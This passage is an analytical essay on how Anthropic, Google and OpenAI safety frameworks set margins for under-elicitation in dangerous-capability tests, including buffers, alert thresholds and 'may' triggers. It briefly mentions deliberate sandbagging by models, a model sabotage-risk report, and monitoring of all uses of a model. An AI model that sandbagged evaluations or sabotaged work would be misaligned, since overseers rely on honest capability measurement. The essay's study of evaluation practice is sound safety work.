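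Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains a numerical margin. The first version, from 2023, included a 6× buffer, meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous capability. It also specified spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both figures with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely.

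The original buffer had been hard to apply. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not explicitly design its tests in one area to establish the 6× buffer, and relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. But according to the research that AISI cites, better elicitation is equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, so the shortfall in a badly elicited test could alone have used up a sixfold buffer.

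Removing an unsupported number was defensible, but the replacement is harder for outsiders to check. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy would have required only if the model had crossed the threshold. Doing some of the required work early, because the measurement is too uncertain, works like a safety margin.

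Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" set below its critical capability levels, which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If rapid progress makes this "safety buffer" inadequate, Google can test more often or move the alert thresholds. It can also adjust a threshold if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level. The buffer is mainly meant to allow for progress between assessments, and the framework doesn't give its size, so an outsider can't tell how much of it, if any, is for under-elicitation.

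The framework does address under-elicitation in a note about automated AI research. Google accepts that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than it does when assessing risk, and that its evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. There it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. This is a good way to reduce the shortfall, because Google observes the use it is worried about instead of estimating it from a test, but it can't do the same for biological weapons.

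OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company respond to deliberate sandbagging either by finding elicitation that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The same choice would make sense for ordinary under-elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. This fits poorly with OpenAI's later description of its maximum-effort tests as giving an upper bound.

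OpenAI has acted before it was sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In June 2025, it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached its High threshold for biology. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on August 7 the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It applied its strictest security to work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Many research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

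OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, so acting on "may" takes a lot of computing. Part of the tightening followed a separate security incident, which makes it hard to work out how much of that computing is due to the early trigger alone. Still, a trigger based on "may" handles under-elicitation better than one that requires a score above the line, because doubt about the test can be a reason to act. The weakness of such a trigger is that "may" is vague. In the 52% example, it could describe a 5% or a 60% chance that the model is over the threshold, and a company under commercial pressure could choose whichever reading suits it.

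All three companies describe their thresholds mainly in words, such as whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A margin in percentage points makes sense only after someone has decided which test score matches that description. That decision may be more uncertain than the shortfall, so a company could correct its scores carefully and still set its threshold at the wrong score.

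Margins also become harder to keep as models improve. *Safety Cases* (2024) says the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe could be strong, but only with a large margin, because later scaffolding might make the model more capable. Its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, an early and very limited language model. It says the argument would probably work poorly for systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks, since they would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities. In the example with the 13-point guard band, a model that scores between 37% and 60% can't pass without a stronger test. Once most new models score in that range, developers will have to improve their elicitation or add the safeguards anyway.
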